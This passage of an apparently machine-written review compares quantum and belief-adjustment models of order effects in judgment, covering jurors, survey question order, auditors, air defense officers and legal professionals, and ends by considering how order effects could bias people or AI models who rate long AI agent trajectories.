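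When the prosecution speaks, the juror adopts its viewpoint, drops the two parts of the belief that don't fit incriminating evidence, and rescales the rest to length 1. The squared size of the remaining "guilty" part is the probability of guilt. When the defense speaks, the juror does the same from the defense's viewpoint, dropping the parts that don't fit exonerating evidence. These operations do not commute, and the last viewpoint has the most influence, so the model produces a recency effect.

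Busemeyer and colleagues compared this model with the averaging version of the belief-adjustment model, using the experiment with 291 students described earlier. Each model had four free parameters, one for each kind of evidence (weak or strong, from either side), and had to reproduce 12 average judgments. The quantum model's typical error was about 2 percentage points, and the averaging model's was nearly 8. Their predictions for the order effects were:

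| Prosecution | Defense | Observed gap | Quantum model | Averaging model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The quantum model is closer in every row. But about half of the averaging model's total squared error comes from judgments that students made after hearing only one side, when order could not have affected them. For example, the averaging model predicts a 40% probability of guilt after a strong defense alone, but the students said 28%. Much of the comparison therefore depends on how people respond to a single piece of evidence.

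Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility, and Busemeyer and colleagues say the relative complexity of these two is unknown. But they took the form of the rotations from earlier work on other tasks, which makes it less likely that they tailored the quantum model to these data.

The adding version is a stronger rival. It also fits the juror data well with four parameters, though the quantum model fits better. Trueblood and Busemeyer ran another experiment, using extreme evidence, to distinguish the two models, and the results favored the quantum model.

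They also used data from McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), who studied how people's confidence changes after hearing both sides of a dispute. A weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other, especially when the other side's case had been strong. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, give the figures for a strong prosecution and a weak defense. Confidence in guilt was 0.72 when the defense came last and 0.75 when the prosecution did, a slight recency effect.

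McKenzie and colleagues proposed that people hold a case to a demanding standard, so a weak defense can count against the defendant. In the belief-adjustment model, this corresponds to a reference point above zero. Trueblood and Busemeyer therefore gave that model a free reference point, along with a curve that converts beliefs into responses. The expanded belief-adjustment model had more parameters than the quantum model but still fit the data less well.

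That result favors the quantum model, though Busemeyer and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it always does better. Comparisons of fit also depend on which rival model the researchers choose. The quantum account makes a prediction about surveys that has no free parameters, which would be a harder test.

### The QQ equality

Suppose a survey asks yes-or-no questions A and B in both orders. Write AyBy for yes to A followed by yes to B, and so on. Wang and Busemeyer showed that, if nothing but the first answer changes the respondent's belief before the second question, then

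P(AyBy) + P(AnBn) = P(ByAy) + P(BnAn)

Under the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the chance of giving the same answer to both questions does not depend on their order, even if the answers to each question change. The arrows above satisfy it, because 0.35 + 0.15 and 0.48 + 0.02 both equal 0.50.

The proof is short. Let M be the projection for yes to A, N the projection for yes to B, and I the operation that changes nothing, so that I − M and I − N are the projections for no. For a belief vector ψ with real coordinates, the chance of the same answer in the order A, B is

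ψᵀ[MNM + (I − M)(I − N)(I − M)]ψ

Projecting twice onto the same answer is the same as projecting once, so MM = M. Multiplying out the brackets then leaves

ψᵀ[I − M − N + MN + NM]ψ

Swapping M and N doesn't change this expression, so the order B, A gives the same total. The term for two yeses, MNM, becomes NMN, so order can still affect the individual answers. The proof works for any number of dimensions.

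Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls, counting only people who gave one of the two answers:

| Questions | Change in "yes" to the first-named when asked second | Change in "yes" to the second-named when asked second | Same answer to both, first-named asked first | Same answer to both, second-named asked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | +5 points | −9 points | 78% | 78% |
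| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? | −7 points | +3 points | 60% | 59% |
| Do many white people dislike Black people, and vice versa? | +12 points | +10 points | 82% | 80% |
| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | −12 points | −13 points | 66% | 81% |

The first three polls show quite different order effects, but all fit the equality closely. The fourth clearly violates it. Wang and Busemeyer explain that Gallup's interviewers described the charges against each player just before asking about him, so respondents received new information between the questions. The proof of the equality does require that respondents receive none, though a skeptic might call the explanation an excuse because the poll was already public when they wrote.

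They also ran two laboratory experiments with 224 people each. The chance of giving the same answer differed between orders by 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, but samples of this size could easily miss a moderate violation.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 nationally representative surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. The results strongly supported the equality.

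This is more impressive than a good fit, because the researchers had no parameters to adjust. But it supports the juror model only indirectly, because the equality assumes that people learn nothing between their answers, whereas jurors are supposed to learn from the evidence they hear between judgments.

### Stricter equations

The two-dimensional model makes stronger predictions than the QQ equality. If the directions for "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" are at an angle θ, anyone who has just said yes to one has a cos²θ chance of saying yes to the other. The model predicts the same probability for a no after a no, in either order. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, call these equalities the Grand Reciprocity equations.

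The Clinton and Gore poll is far from meeting these conditions, which require four percentages to be equal. When Clinton came first, 92% of those who said yes to him also said yes to Gore, and 62% of those who said no to him also said no to Gore. When Gore came first, the corresponding figures were 74% and 89%. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found that most of the data sets they examined also failed to meet the conditions.

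Defenders can reply that the two-dimensional model was only an illustration. In a larger model, a plane or a larger space can represent an answer instead of a single direction, because different sets of beliefs may lead to the same "yes". The stricter equations then no longer apply, but the QQ equality still does. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to specify which larger model they mean, so that others can test it. They add that if complex questions break down into elementary ones, with a single direction for each answer, the stricter equations should hold for the elementary questions.

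Differences between people might also reconcile the simple model with the survey results. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that they can't, because equations that hold for each person also hold for an average, but a survey's percentages don't weight everyone equally. The 92% above comes mainly from people who were likely to say yes to Clinton, and the 62% from people who were likely to say no. If the two groups also differ in how closely they associate the two politicians, the percentages can differ even though the equations hold for each person.

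### Classical models that satisfy the equality

Survey responses can satisfy the QQ equality even if respondents don't follow quantum rules. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a classical mechanism that always satisfies it. The respondent repeats the first answer with some fixed probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first.

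Suppose r is 0.3, and that Clinton gets 50% and Gore 70% when each is asked about first. When they come second, Clinton gets 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%, and Gore gets 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64%. These changes are close to the ones Gallup found. The chance that a respondent gives the same answer to both questions is 65% in either order.

This mechanism does not explain the surveys as a group, though. It always moves the two ratings toward each other, but the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart. It also predicts that the order effect grows with the difference between the two ratings. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues tested this prediction and found a correlation of only 0.04. They also considered a model based on anchoring and adjustment, which satisfies the equality only if its biases in the two orders are equal.

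In another classical model, people estimate probabilities from a noisy sample of memories, and the first question primes some of those memories. This model can account for the QQ equality and for two other regularities in probability judgments that the quantum model can't explain.

Bayesian models can also produce question-order effects. Wang and Busemeyer object that a Bayesian would have to treat the order itself as information, which merely redescribes the result. But a respondent might believe that the answers to two questions are correlated, and so learn something about the second by settling the first. A model built on this idea needs fewer parameters than the quantum one. However, it satisfies the QQ equality only under certain conditions, so its supporters have to explain why so many surveys meet them.

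### Asking the same question again

In the quantum model, someone who answers a question and is immediately asked it again is certain to give the same answer. A different question in between removes that certainty. Suppose a respondent in the 45° example says Clinton is honest, answers the question about Gore, and is then asked about Clinton again. The model predicts a 50% chance of another yes, which would mean that half of the people who called Clinton honest change their answer within a minute. That is hard to believe.

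People may remember their first answer and want to be consistent, but to represent this, the model needs something besides the belief vector. Kang cites work by Ozawa and Khrennikov, who use a more general kind of quantum measurement. In their model, question order can matter and people can repeat their earlier answers, and the QQ equality still holds.

This shows that quantum models can accommodate stable answers, but the prediction becomes weaker because other models with generalized measurements can violate the equality. If only the basic quantum account makes the precise prediction and only the generalized one plausibly describes how people answer repeated questions, data that satisfy the equality don't clearly support either account.

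### Question-order audits of language models

Kang mainly wanted to find out whether the QQ equality can help audit language models, which some researchers use as stand-ins for survey respondents. In the audit, a researcher asks a model two yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation when asking the second. The researcher records the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers, then repeats the procedure with the answer labels swapped.

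In a pilot with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, the answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs. When Kang told the model to play a survey respondent, they were nearly deterministic for 7 of 8 pairs. Swapping the labels changed several of the results.

The equality is almost useless as a test when a model's answers are nearly certain. If a model always answers yes to both questions, both sides of the equation equal 1, and the model passes, but the result gives no information about how it produces its answers. If reversing the question order changes one answer, one side falls to 0, and the model fails by the largest possible margin. Kang therefore recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough before interpreting either result.

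The pilot tested one small model, so it can't show how common question-order effects are in other models. It also did not give the model evidence to evaluate, so it did not measure primacy or recency as defined here.

### Does an interim judgment change later ones?

If answering a question changes a belief, then asking for a judgment partway through a series of evidence should affect later judgments. Classical models of evidence accumulation usually assume that answering doesn't change the belief. In a Markov model, for example, the belief has a definite position on a scale at every moment and moves as evidence arrives, but reporting the position doesn't move it. In a quantum model, the belief is spread over many positions until the person responds. The response narrows it down, so later evidence acts on a different state.

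An earlier experiment with moving dots had found such an effect. Nine people watched the dots, and on some trials they had to choose left or right after half a second. Their later confidence ratings were less extreme on those trials, and the difference was significant for six of the nine.

In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) tested whether a rating has the same effect as a choice. Eleven people each completed about 1,000 trials, rating the probability that dots were moving right at two moments per trial. The researchers compared their ratings at 1.5 seconds on trials where they had already given a rating at 0.5 seconds with those on trials where they had not.

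The first rating had little effect. The difference was significant only when 2% of the dots moved together, the hardest of four levels, where the test statistic was 38.0 against a threshold of 33.9. At the other levels, the statistic was between 25 and 28. One modest result out of four is weak evidence, and it would narrowly miss significance after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers also fitted the quantum and Markov models to trials with ratings one second apart and used them to predict trials with ratings two seconds apart. Each model had two free parameters per difficulty level. The quantum model predicted better at all four levels. But the displays had varied from trial to trial, and when the researchers built this variation into the Markov model, it did better than the quantum model at the two easier levels and worse at the two harder ones. They conclude that an accurate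 account needs features of both models.

It is also unclear which responses are supposed to change a belief. In their 2011 paper on jurors, Busemeyer and colleagues say that a probability rating leaves the juror as uncertain as before, while a firm verdict may not. In the 2019 model, a rating is enough to narrow the belief. Unless the theory specifies in advance which responses change a belief, it can accommodate either result.

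Wojciechowski and colleagues found a clearer effect of intermediate ratings in legal cases. They gave summaries of six real cases to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, attorneys and people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Participants rated guilt at the end, and for half of the cases they also rated it after the first part. This extra rating moved the final one further toward whichever side came last. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

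Participants completed the booklets on their own, so they could have looked ahead. A laboratory follow-up with students replicated the effect. It did not appear when the students judged slightly altered versions of the cases three weeks later, perhaps because many of them recognized the cases.

A quantum model can explain the effect, but only with an assumption about where the belief starts. Put "guilty" at 0° and "innocent" at 90°, and let the exonerating part rotate the belief by 60° toward "innocent". The table compares two people who are equally convinced of guilt after the first part, treating the interim judgment as a choice between guilty and innocent:

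| Belief after the incriminating part | Final probability of innocence, no interim judgment | Final probability of innocence, with an interim judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20° from "guilty", on the side away from "innocent" | 41% | 69% |
| 20° from "guilty", on the side toward "innocent" | 97% | 69% |

The interim judgment increases recency in the first row and reduces it in the second. Wojciechowski and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a starting point like the one in the first row.

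The belief-adjustment model offers a simpler explanation. Asking for a rating after the first part changes the response mode from end-of-sequence to step-by-step, which should favor recency. This also fits Mink and Briggs's finding that readers showed recency only if they also gave a rating halfway through.

Interim judgments can also make people stick to their first opinion. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos (2016) in which people who judged guilt or innocence more often were less likely to abandon their initial belief. A quantum model can produce this effect. Suppose a juror starts certain of innocence, and three pieces of evidence each rotate the belief by 30° toward guilt. If the juror answers only at the end, the belief has rotated 90° and the juror will say "guilty". If the juror must answer after each piece, each answer of "innocent" returns the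 belief to its starting point. The chance of answering "innocent" all three times is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

Ordinary commitment to a stated opinion would have a similar effect. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask some people for a private judgment and others for one they must defend. Commitment should have a stronger effect in the second group. The basic quantum model predicts no difference between the groups if both give the same kind of answer.

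## Auditors, military officers and other professionals

An audit resembles an order-effects experiment. The auditor checks a company's accounts over several weeks, receives reassuring and worrying evidence piece by piece from different sources, and must give one opinion at the end. This resemblance is a large part of why researchers have so often tested the belief-adjustment model on auditors.

Many of these experiments use the "going concern" judgment, in which the auditor estimates whether a client will stay in business for the next twelve months. Mixed evidence is normal because professional standards require auditors to consider both facts that cast doubt on the company's survival and facts that might offset them. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) point out in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* that the standards generally don't specify the order in which to consider them.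 Audit work also includes something like both response modes. The auditor who collects the evidence can revise an opinion after each item, while a reviewer reads the finished file and judges it once.

### The first experiments

*Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (Ashton and Ashton, 1988) reports five experiments with simplified audit cases. Auditors' beliefs depended on the order of the evidence and on how the researchers presented it. The auditors also revised their beliefs more after evidence against their current view than after evidence for it, whereas earlier research had suggested that people in general respond more to confirming evidence.

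That sounds like a good quality in an auditor, but in the belief-adjustment model it also leads to recency.

In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, using more detailed cases. Two experiments used consistent evidence, all favorable in one and all unfavorable in the other, and neither produced a significant order effect. The other two used mixed evidence, in series of two or four items. Auditors who answered after every item showed recency in both of these experiments, while those who answered only at the end showed it in just one.

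Tubbs and colleagues concluded that the results support the model, and the results for step-by-step responding do. The lack of an order effect at the end of one series is harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts recency if the items were complex and primacy if they were simple.

The null results for consistent evidence also do not rule out an order effect. If the experiments were about equal in size, roughly 31 auditors saw the evidence in each order, and a comparison of groups that size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. The 1993 study of consistent and inconsistent evidence did find recency in consistent series when the items differed enough in strength.

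### How large the effect is

Koch and colleagues tested auditors in Germany from one of the four largest accounting firms, using a case based on a real audit of a company in financial trouble. The auditors read background information and financial statements, estimated the company's chance of survival, and then received equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable items of evidence in separate blocks.

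| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors in the analysis | 161 | 92 |
| Average experience | 10.9 years | 13.1 years |
| Additional evidence | 4 items, averaging 47.5 words | 8 items, averaging 72.5 words |
| When they judged again | After every item | Once, after all the items |
| Change in belief, favorable items last | +8.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Change in belief, unfavorable items last | −4.0 points | −10.9 points |
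| Recency effect | 12.4 points | 11.7 points |

The first experiment's results can be used to check the model's recency formula. When the favorable items came first, they moved the auditors about 44% of the way from their starting belief to certainty that the company would survive. When the unfavorable items came first, they removed about 37% of the starting belief. If the same fractions apply to items that come last, the recency effect should be about 15 points, not far from the 12.4 points Koch and colleagues observed.

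In the second experiment, the auditors received all eight items together but still showed an order effect. Seeing the evidence together was one possible reason why some of Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors showed none.

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, also gave auditors eight items and asked for a judgment at the end, but found no order effect. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of material. Kennedy's items averaged 13.3 words and had no background story, for a total of about 106 words, compared with 580 in Koch and colleagues' second experiment. Kennedy's auditors could therefore probably consider all the items at once. This explanation is plausible and fits the model's account of complexity, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

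*"Order Effects" Revisited* (2006) distinguishes recency, which is extra weight on the items read last, from a "trend effect", which is extra weight on the latest events. An auditor might justify a trend effect by arguing that a company's condition changes, so the newest facts are the best guide to the next twelve months. That argument applies to the date of the evidence, not its position in the file. Auditors who received mixed evidence without dates still showed recency. They might have assumed that the later items were newer, but the evidence gave them no reason to.

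### From beliefs to decisions

A 12-point shift matters only if it changes what the auditor does. In *The Auditor's Going-Concern Decision*, Asare (1992) examined how differences in auditors' judgments carry over into their actions. *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* (2006) provides some evidence from 81 auditors and 104 postgraduate auditing students. Participants who read the favorable evidence last were more confident that the client would survive and chose less severe audit reports.

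In Koch and colleagues' first experiment, the average belief in the company's survival after all four items was 63.4% when the favorable items came last and 48.7% when the unfavorable ones did, with a standard deviation of about 20 points in each group. If beliefs were normally distributed and every auditor issued a warning when their belief was below 50%, about 25% of the first group would warn investors, compared with 53% of the second. A small part of this gap comes from a difference in starting beliefs. The same shift in belief would change few reports if the company were clearly hopeless or clearly sound.

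The order of information also affects tax professionals' advice. In *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990) asked them about tax treatments whose legality was ambiguous. Order affected both how reasonable they judged a treatment to be and whether they recommended it to the client. The client's preference affected neither. The professionals' personal attitudes influenced their recommendations but not their judgments of reasonableness.

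All of these decisions were simulated. In a real audit, other people usually check the work before the firm signs the report, and they might catch the error or repeat it.

### Whether experience helps

The evidence is divided on whether experience protects professionals from order effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced recency in auditors. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, found no such reduction among 57 auditors who judged whether a company's internal controls could prevent serious accounting errors. In the Spanish study, neither experience nor the wording of the hypothesis reduced recency.

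In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei and colleagues found that the order of information influenced experienced tax professionals but the client's preference did not. The reverse was true for inexperienced professionals. Experience may have taught professionals to ignore what the client wanted and concentrate on the evidence, leaving them open to a bias in how they combined it.

The type of experience may matter more than the amount. Koch and colleagues found that neither rank nor years in auditing reduced recency. But their case was about a steel company, and in the first experiment, auditors with more experience of the steel industry showed less recency. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of industry experience reduced the effect by about 4 percentage points. There was no such benefit in the second experiment, which used longer evidence.

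Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000) point to a possible reason in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*. Experience makes a task more familiar but doesn't reduce the amount to read, so under the belief-adjustment model even experts should show recency when there is enough material. Kennedy's results fit this, because auditors showed no order effect on a very short case while MBA students showed recency. Messier and Tubbs's result fits less well, because they found that experience helped with evidence they described as complex.

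Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, tested a different idea, that confidence determines the direction of the order effect. People who are confident in a belief should hold on to it, which favors primacy, while people who are unsure should be more easily swayed by contrasting evidence, which favors recency. Wang and colleagues later offered a similar explanation for why their students' recency effect disappeared with training.

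Morton gave 85 experienced auditors and 50 undergraduates either a short or a long series of evidence about a client's internal controls, half favorable and half unfavorable. Confidence predicted the differences in order effects among the students but not among the auditors. Whenever a group of experienced auditors showed an order effect, it was recency. The results don't support the idea that experts become so sure of their first impression that they stop attending to later evidence. There was also no sign that a long series produces primacy in experts, although the study could have missed a smaller shift toward it.

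Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed studies of auditing, tax and financial accounting and likewise described some of the results as mixed. They point out that most studies vary one factor at a time, so they can't show how the factors interact. This is a particular problem for studying experience if its benefit depends on how much there is to read. Monroe and Ng, in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, say that recency may not affect every audit task, so researchers need to find out which conditions cause it and which prevent it.

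### Accountability, documentation and review

Tetlock's experiment left open whether accountable people compare all the evidence or just give more weight to late items, which would increase recency. Kennedy's experiment supports the first explanation. Kennedy regards recency as a bias that people can overcome with more effort, and Koch and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces it. But the auditors showed no recency to begin with, so the reduction must have come from the students, and the experiment doesn't show how much accountability helps experts.

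Kennedy notes that audit researchers had documented recency in people who did not have to justify their judgments, whereas real auditors usually do. If accountability reduces recency in experts too, laboratory studies may overstate how strong it is in practice.

Several other remedies make auditors return to the evidence:

- **Documentation.** Koch and colleagues cite Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, as evidence that requiring auditors to document their work reduces recency. An auditor who has to write down the reasons for a judgment presumably has to think about the early items again.
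- **Self-review.** Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, found recency in the going-concern judgments of staff auditors, and a simple technique for reviewing their own work eliminated it.
- **Group judgment.** In *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors from large American firms showed recency when they judged alone, but it largely disappeared when they judged in groups.

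Discussion must have contributed to the group result, perhaps because one member brought up an early item that others had discounted. Averaging alone can't explain it. If everyone in a group has read the bad news last, they will all tend to be too pessimistic, and their average judgment will be too. Averaging would cancel the effect only if some members had read the evidence in the opposite order.

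Review by a more senior auditor has less support as a way to correct recency effects. Messier and Tubbs studied auditors reviewing a subordinate's judgment that already contained a recency effect. They expected the outcome to depend on the reviewer's experience, but found only weak support for this. Reviewers have a chance to correct the judgment if they return to the evidence, but may anchor on the subordinate's conclusion if they start from it.

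Some auditors seem not to need such procedures. Koch and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure professional skepticism, including three traits that concern evidence: a questioning mind, a tendency to suspend judgment and a desire for knowledge. In the first experiment, the recency effect was 16.5 points among auditors who scored below the median on these traits and 7.6 points among those who scored above it.

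The more skeptical auditors differed from their colleagues mainly in reacting less when unfavorable evidence followed favorable evidence. Unfavorable items lowered their belief by 21.5 points when presented first and 22.3 when presented last, compared with 19.2 and 27.0 for the less skeptical auditors. The two groups did not differ in how relevant they considered the evidence.

The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.087). In the second experiment, skeptical auditors reported more effort. Effort seemed to reduce recency, but the evidence for that effect was similarly weak (p = 0.092). A firm would have better reason to require self-review than to select its auditors by questionnaire.

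### Air defense officers

The clearest exception to recency among experts comes from officers who operate Patriot, an American air defense missile system. They must decide from a few pieces of information whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and whether to fire at it. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under some conditions, the order of the information changed how the officers identified an aircraft and what action they took against it.

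The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when military officers judge a short series of conflicting items. But Adelman and colleagues (1997), in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on Order Effects*, found primacy when the officers could explain away the latest conflicting information, and recency or no effect when they couldn't.

Suppose an aircraft sends the correct identification signal and then leaves the corridor reserved for friendly flights. An officer who already thinks the aircraft is friendly might decide that the pilot is avoiding a storm. An officer who sees the aircraft outside the corridor before receiving the signal has no reason to look for an innocent explanation.

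A small change to the model shows how this can reverse the order effect. In the earlier example with two equally strong items, the belief ends at 0.625 if the favorable item comes last and at 0.375 if the unfavorable one does, a recency effect of 0.25. But if an officer completely explains away a hostile sign that comes last, the belief that the aircraft is friendly stays at 0.75. That is 0.125 higher than when the friendly sign comes last, so the recency effect has become a primacy effect. Primacy appears once the hostile sign has lost more than two-thirds of its strength.

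The original model can't produce this result because its item values are fixed. Adelman and colleagues instead draw on Pennington and Hastie's work on explanations, which Qiao and Lagnado also used to interpret their mock jurors' judgments. The finding also resembles Asch's idea that early words change the meaning of later ones.

The direction of the order effect depended on whether the later information had an innocent explanation, which suggests that the officers reinterpreted that information. If they had only given too much weight to the early information, that should have favored primacy with or without an innocent explanation.

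Reinterpreting evidence can be reasonable. The storm is an equally good explanation whether an officer sees the aircraft leave the corridor before or after receiving the identification signal. Under Bayes' rule, officers who receive the same evidence in different orders should end with the same belief. An order effect arises if people use old information to interpret new information but don't reinterpret the old information in light of the new.

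Two-person teams reinterpreted the information in the same way as individual officers, so adding a second person does not always prevent an order effect. Working in groups helped auditors, but they had to weigh many facts, and a colleague can easily mention one that others have neglected. Two officers who have watched the same track may find the same innocent explanation convincing.

### Judges, lawyers and doctors

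The legal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues gave to people in Poland also allow a comparison between professionals and the public. All four groups showed recency in their final ratings of guilt:

| Group | Participants | Order effect (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with no legal background | 40 | 0.21 |
| Judges | 40 | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 18 | 0.12 |
| Attorneys | 22 | 0.08 |

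The researchers found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.073) and concluded that there is no evidence that legal professionals are less biased. But the average effect for the 80 professionals was about 0.12, little more than half the average for the other participants. With so few prosecutors and attorneys, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study is good evidence that legal training doesn't eliminate recency, but much weaker evidence that training has no effect on it. The differences between groups also varied from case to case, so six cases may be too few to rank the professions.

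Wojciechowski and colleagues also review conflicting results from medicine. Bergus and colleagues found recency when family physicians made a diagnosis. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) later re-examined Bergus's work with the information laid out differently and found no order effect. They suggest that part of the difference came from Bergus asking for an initial judgment, which may have given people an anchor. If so, asking for an early opinion, like asking for the extra rating in the Polish cases, can create part of the order effect that researchers then measure.

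Scientists also showed recency. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* recommends that they use a "time-reversal heuristic", in which they imagine that the results had appeared in the opposite order and ask whether they would reach the same conclusion.

### Which features of expert work matter

Order effects seem to depend more on the nature of the evidence than on professional status, which is a poor predictor of them. Recency is most likely when experts face a lot of detail, the favorable and unfavorable items conflict, and the meaning of each item is reasonably clear. For example, a falling cash balance is bad news wherever it appears in the file, so an auditor can give it too much weight but can't easily interpret it as good news.

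Primacy becomes more likely when later items are ambiguous and people can use the earlier ones to interpret them. For example, an aircraft's change of course can mean several things, so an officer may interpret it in light of earlier evidence. By the same reasoning, an auditor could show primacy if the last item were a vague explanation from the client's management, which a trusting auditor and a suspicious one would read differently. A good test would keep the auditors and the case the same and vary only how ambiguous the last items are.

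Experts may show neither primacy nor recency if the case is brief and familiar, or if something makes them reconsider all the evidence before they answer. A null result can also occur because the study was too small to detect an effect, or because some experts showed primacy and others recency, and the two cancelled out in the average. Few of these studies report enough about individuals to rule out such cancellation.

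Many experiments also put all the favorable evidence in one block and all the unfavorable evidence in another, which produces a larger order effect than a file where the two alternate. In the belief-adjustment model, with the sensitivities implied by Koch and colleagues' first experiment, reversing an alternating series of four items would produce an order effect only about half as large as reversing two blocks. Sorting an expert's file into favorable and unfavorable evidence may therefore make the expert's judgment more dependent on order.

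## What to expect when raters watch long agent trajectories

People who evaluate AI agents have much the same task as an auditor with a client's file. An agent trajectory is the record of what an AI agent observed and did during one task, and what resulted, such as the commands it typed to repair a program and the computer's output. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reviews the record and assigns a score, a label or a preference. Researchers use these ratings to compare agents and sometimes to train them, so an order effect in the ratings could change what agents learn.

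Nobody appears to have published a direct test of order effects in people who rate agent trajectories, so any prediction about these raters has to rely on studies of other tasks.

### What raters see and label

Trajectories vary a lot in length. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. The failed runs had a median of 27 steps, each made up of one round of reasoning and one action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports medians of 33 and 9 steps for two groups of failed runs by teams of agents. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents averaged 73 messages and had about as much text as a short novel.

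Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 runs by agents that operate smartphones. The students could play a video of the run or go through it one screenshot at a time. They also saw the instruction, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. They gave each run a single label, success or failure. This is end-of-sequence responding, except that the students could look back at earlier evidence, which most mock jurors can't do.

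Other projects collect more detailed labels. The ten annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) marked every item of a scoring rubric as pass or fail. For failed runs, they also marked the step that caused the failure and the step where it first became visible. *Annotrace* (2026) presents software for labeling individual steps, partly because a single label for a whole run counts it as a success whenever the final answer is correct.

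In step-by-step responding, a rater says after each step how likely the whole run now is to succeed. Labeling individual steps is different, because a rater who marks step 12 as wrong has judged only that step.

Raters also don't always read a trajectory in chronological order. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from the failing test at the end of a run and traced the problem backward. A rater who works backward and gives extra weight to what they read first will give extra weight to late steps. In *SearchAuditor*, a language model first suggested where the errors might be, and the annotators then checked its suggestions.

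Raters often agree. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of students gave the same label 88% of the time, and in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* the figure was between 89% and 99%, depending on the agent. But agreement is weak evidence against order effects when all the raters see the events in the same order, because they may all give too much weight to the last few steps and make the same mistakes.

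### Six phases or two hundred tool calls

The belief-adjustment model's prediction depends on what the rater counts as one item. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a page. A rater might remember them as six phases: reading the code, finding the bug, writing a fix, testing it, repairing the fix and reporting. Those six complex items make a short series, so the model predicts recency even if the rater answers only at the end. If the rater instead treats each call as a separate item, the series is long and the model predicts a force toward primacy.

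Counting steps doesn't solve the problem, because the model could then predict different order effects for two sets of runs that raters label in the same way. The runs with a median of 9 steps would mostly be short series, and those with a median of 33 would mostly be long.

Models in which old evidence leaks away also make predictions that depend on how often raters update. At the average carry-over rate from urn experiments (0.88), the first of six phases has about 53% of the weight of the last if raters update once per phase. If they update once per step, the first of 27 steps has about 4% of the weight of the last. Later evidence counts more in both cases, but the bias is moderate with updates per phase, while with updates per step the rater has almost forgotten how the run began.

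### Twenty steps and one error

This example shows how much the assumptions matter. A rater in evaluation mode starts with a belief of 0.5 that the agent will complete the task, then watches 19 good steps of strength 0.1 and one error of strength 0.6. Both sensitivities, α and β, start at 1. The entries are the rater's final belief.

| Change in sensitivity | Error at step 2 | Error at step 19 | Predicted order effect |
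| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | 0.43 | Recency of 0.45 |
| Falls by 5% per step | 0.75 | 0.67 | Recency of 0.09 |
| Falls by 10% per step | 0.63 | 0.72 | Primacy of 0.09 |
| Falls by 20% per step | 0.48 | 0.69 | Primacy of 0.21 |
| Falls by 20% after every five steps | 0.79 | 0.63 | Recency of 0.16 |

With constant sensitivity, each good step raises the belief by a tenth of its distance from 1, and the error cuts it by 60%. An error at step 2 lowers the belief from 0.55 to 0.22, but the 18 good steps that follow raise it to 0.88. An error at step 19 lowers it from 0.92 to 0.37, with only one good step left to raise it.

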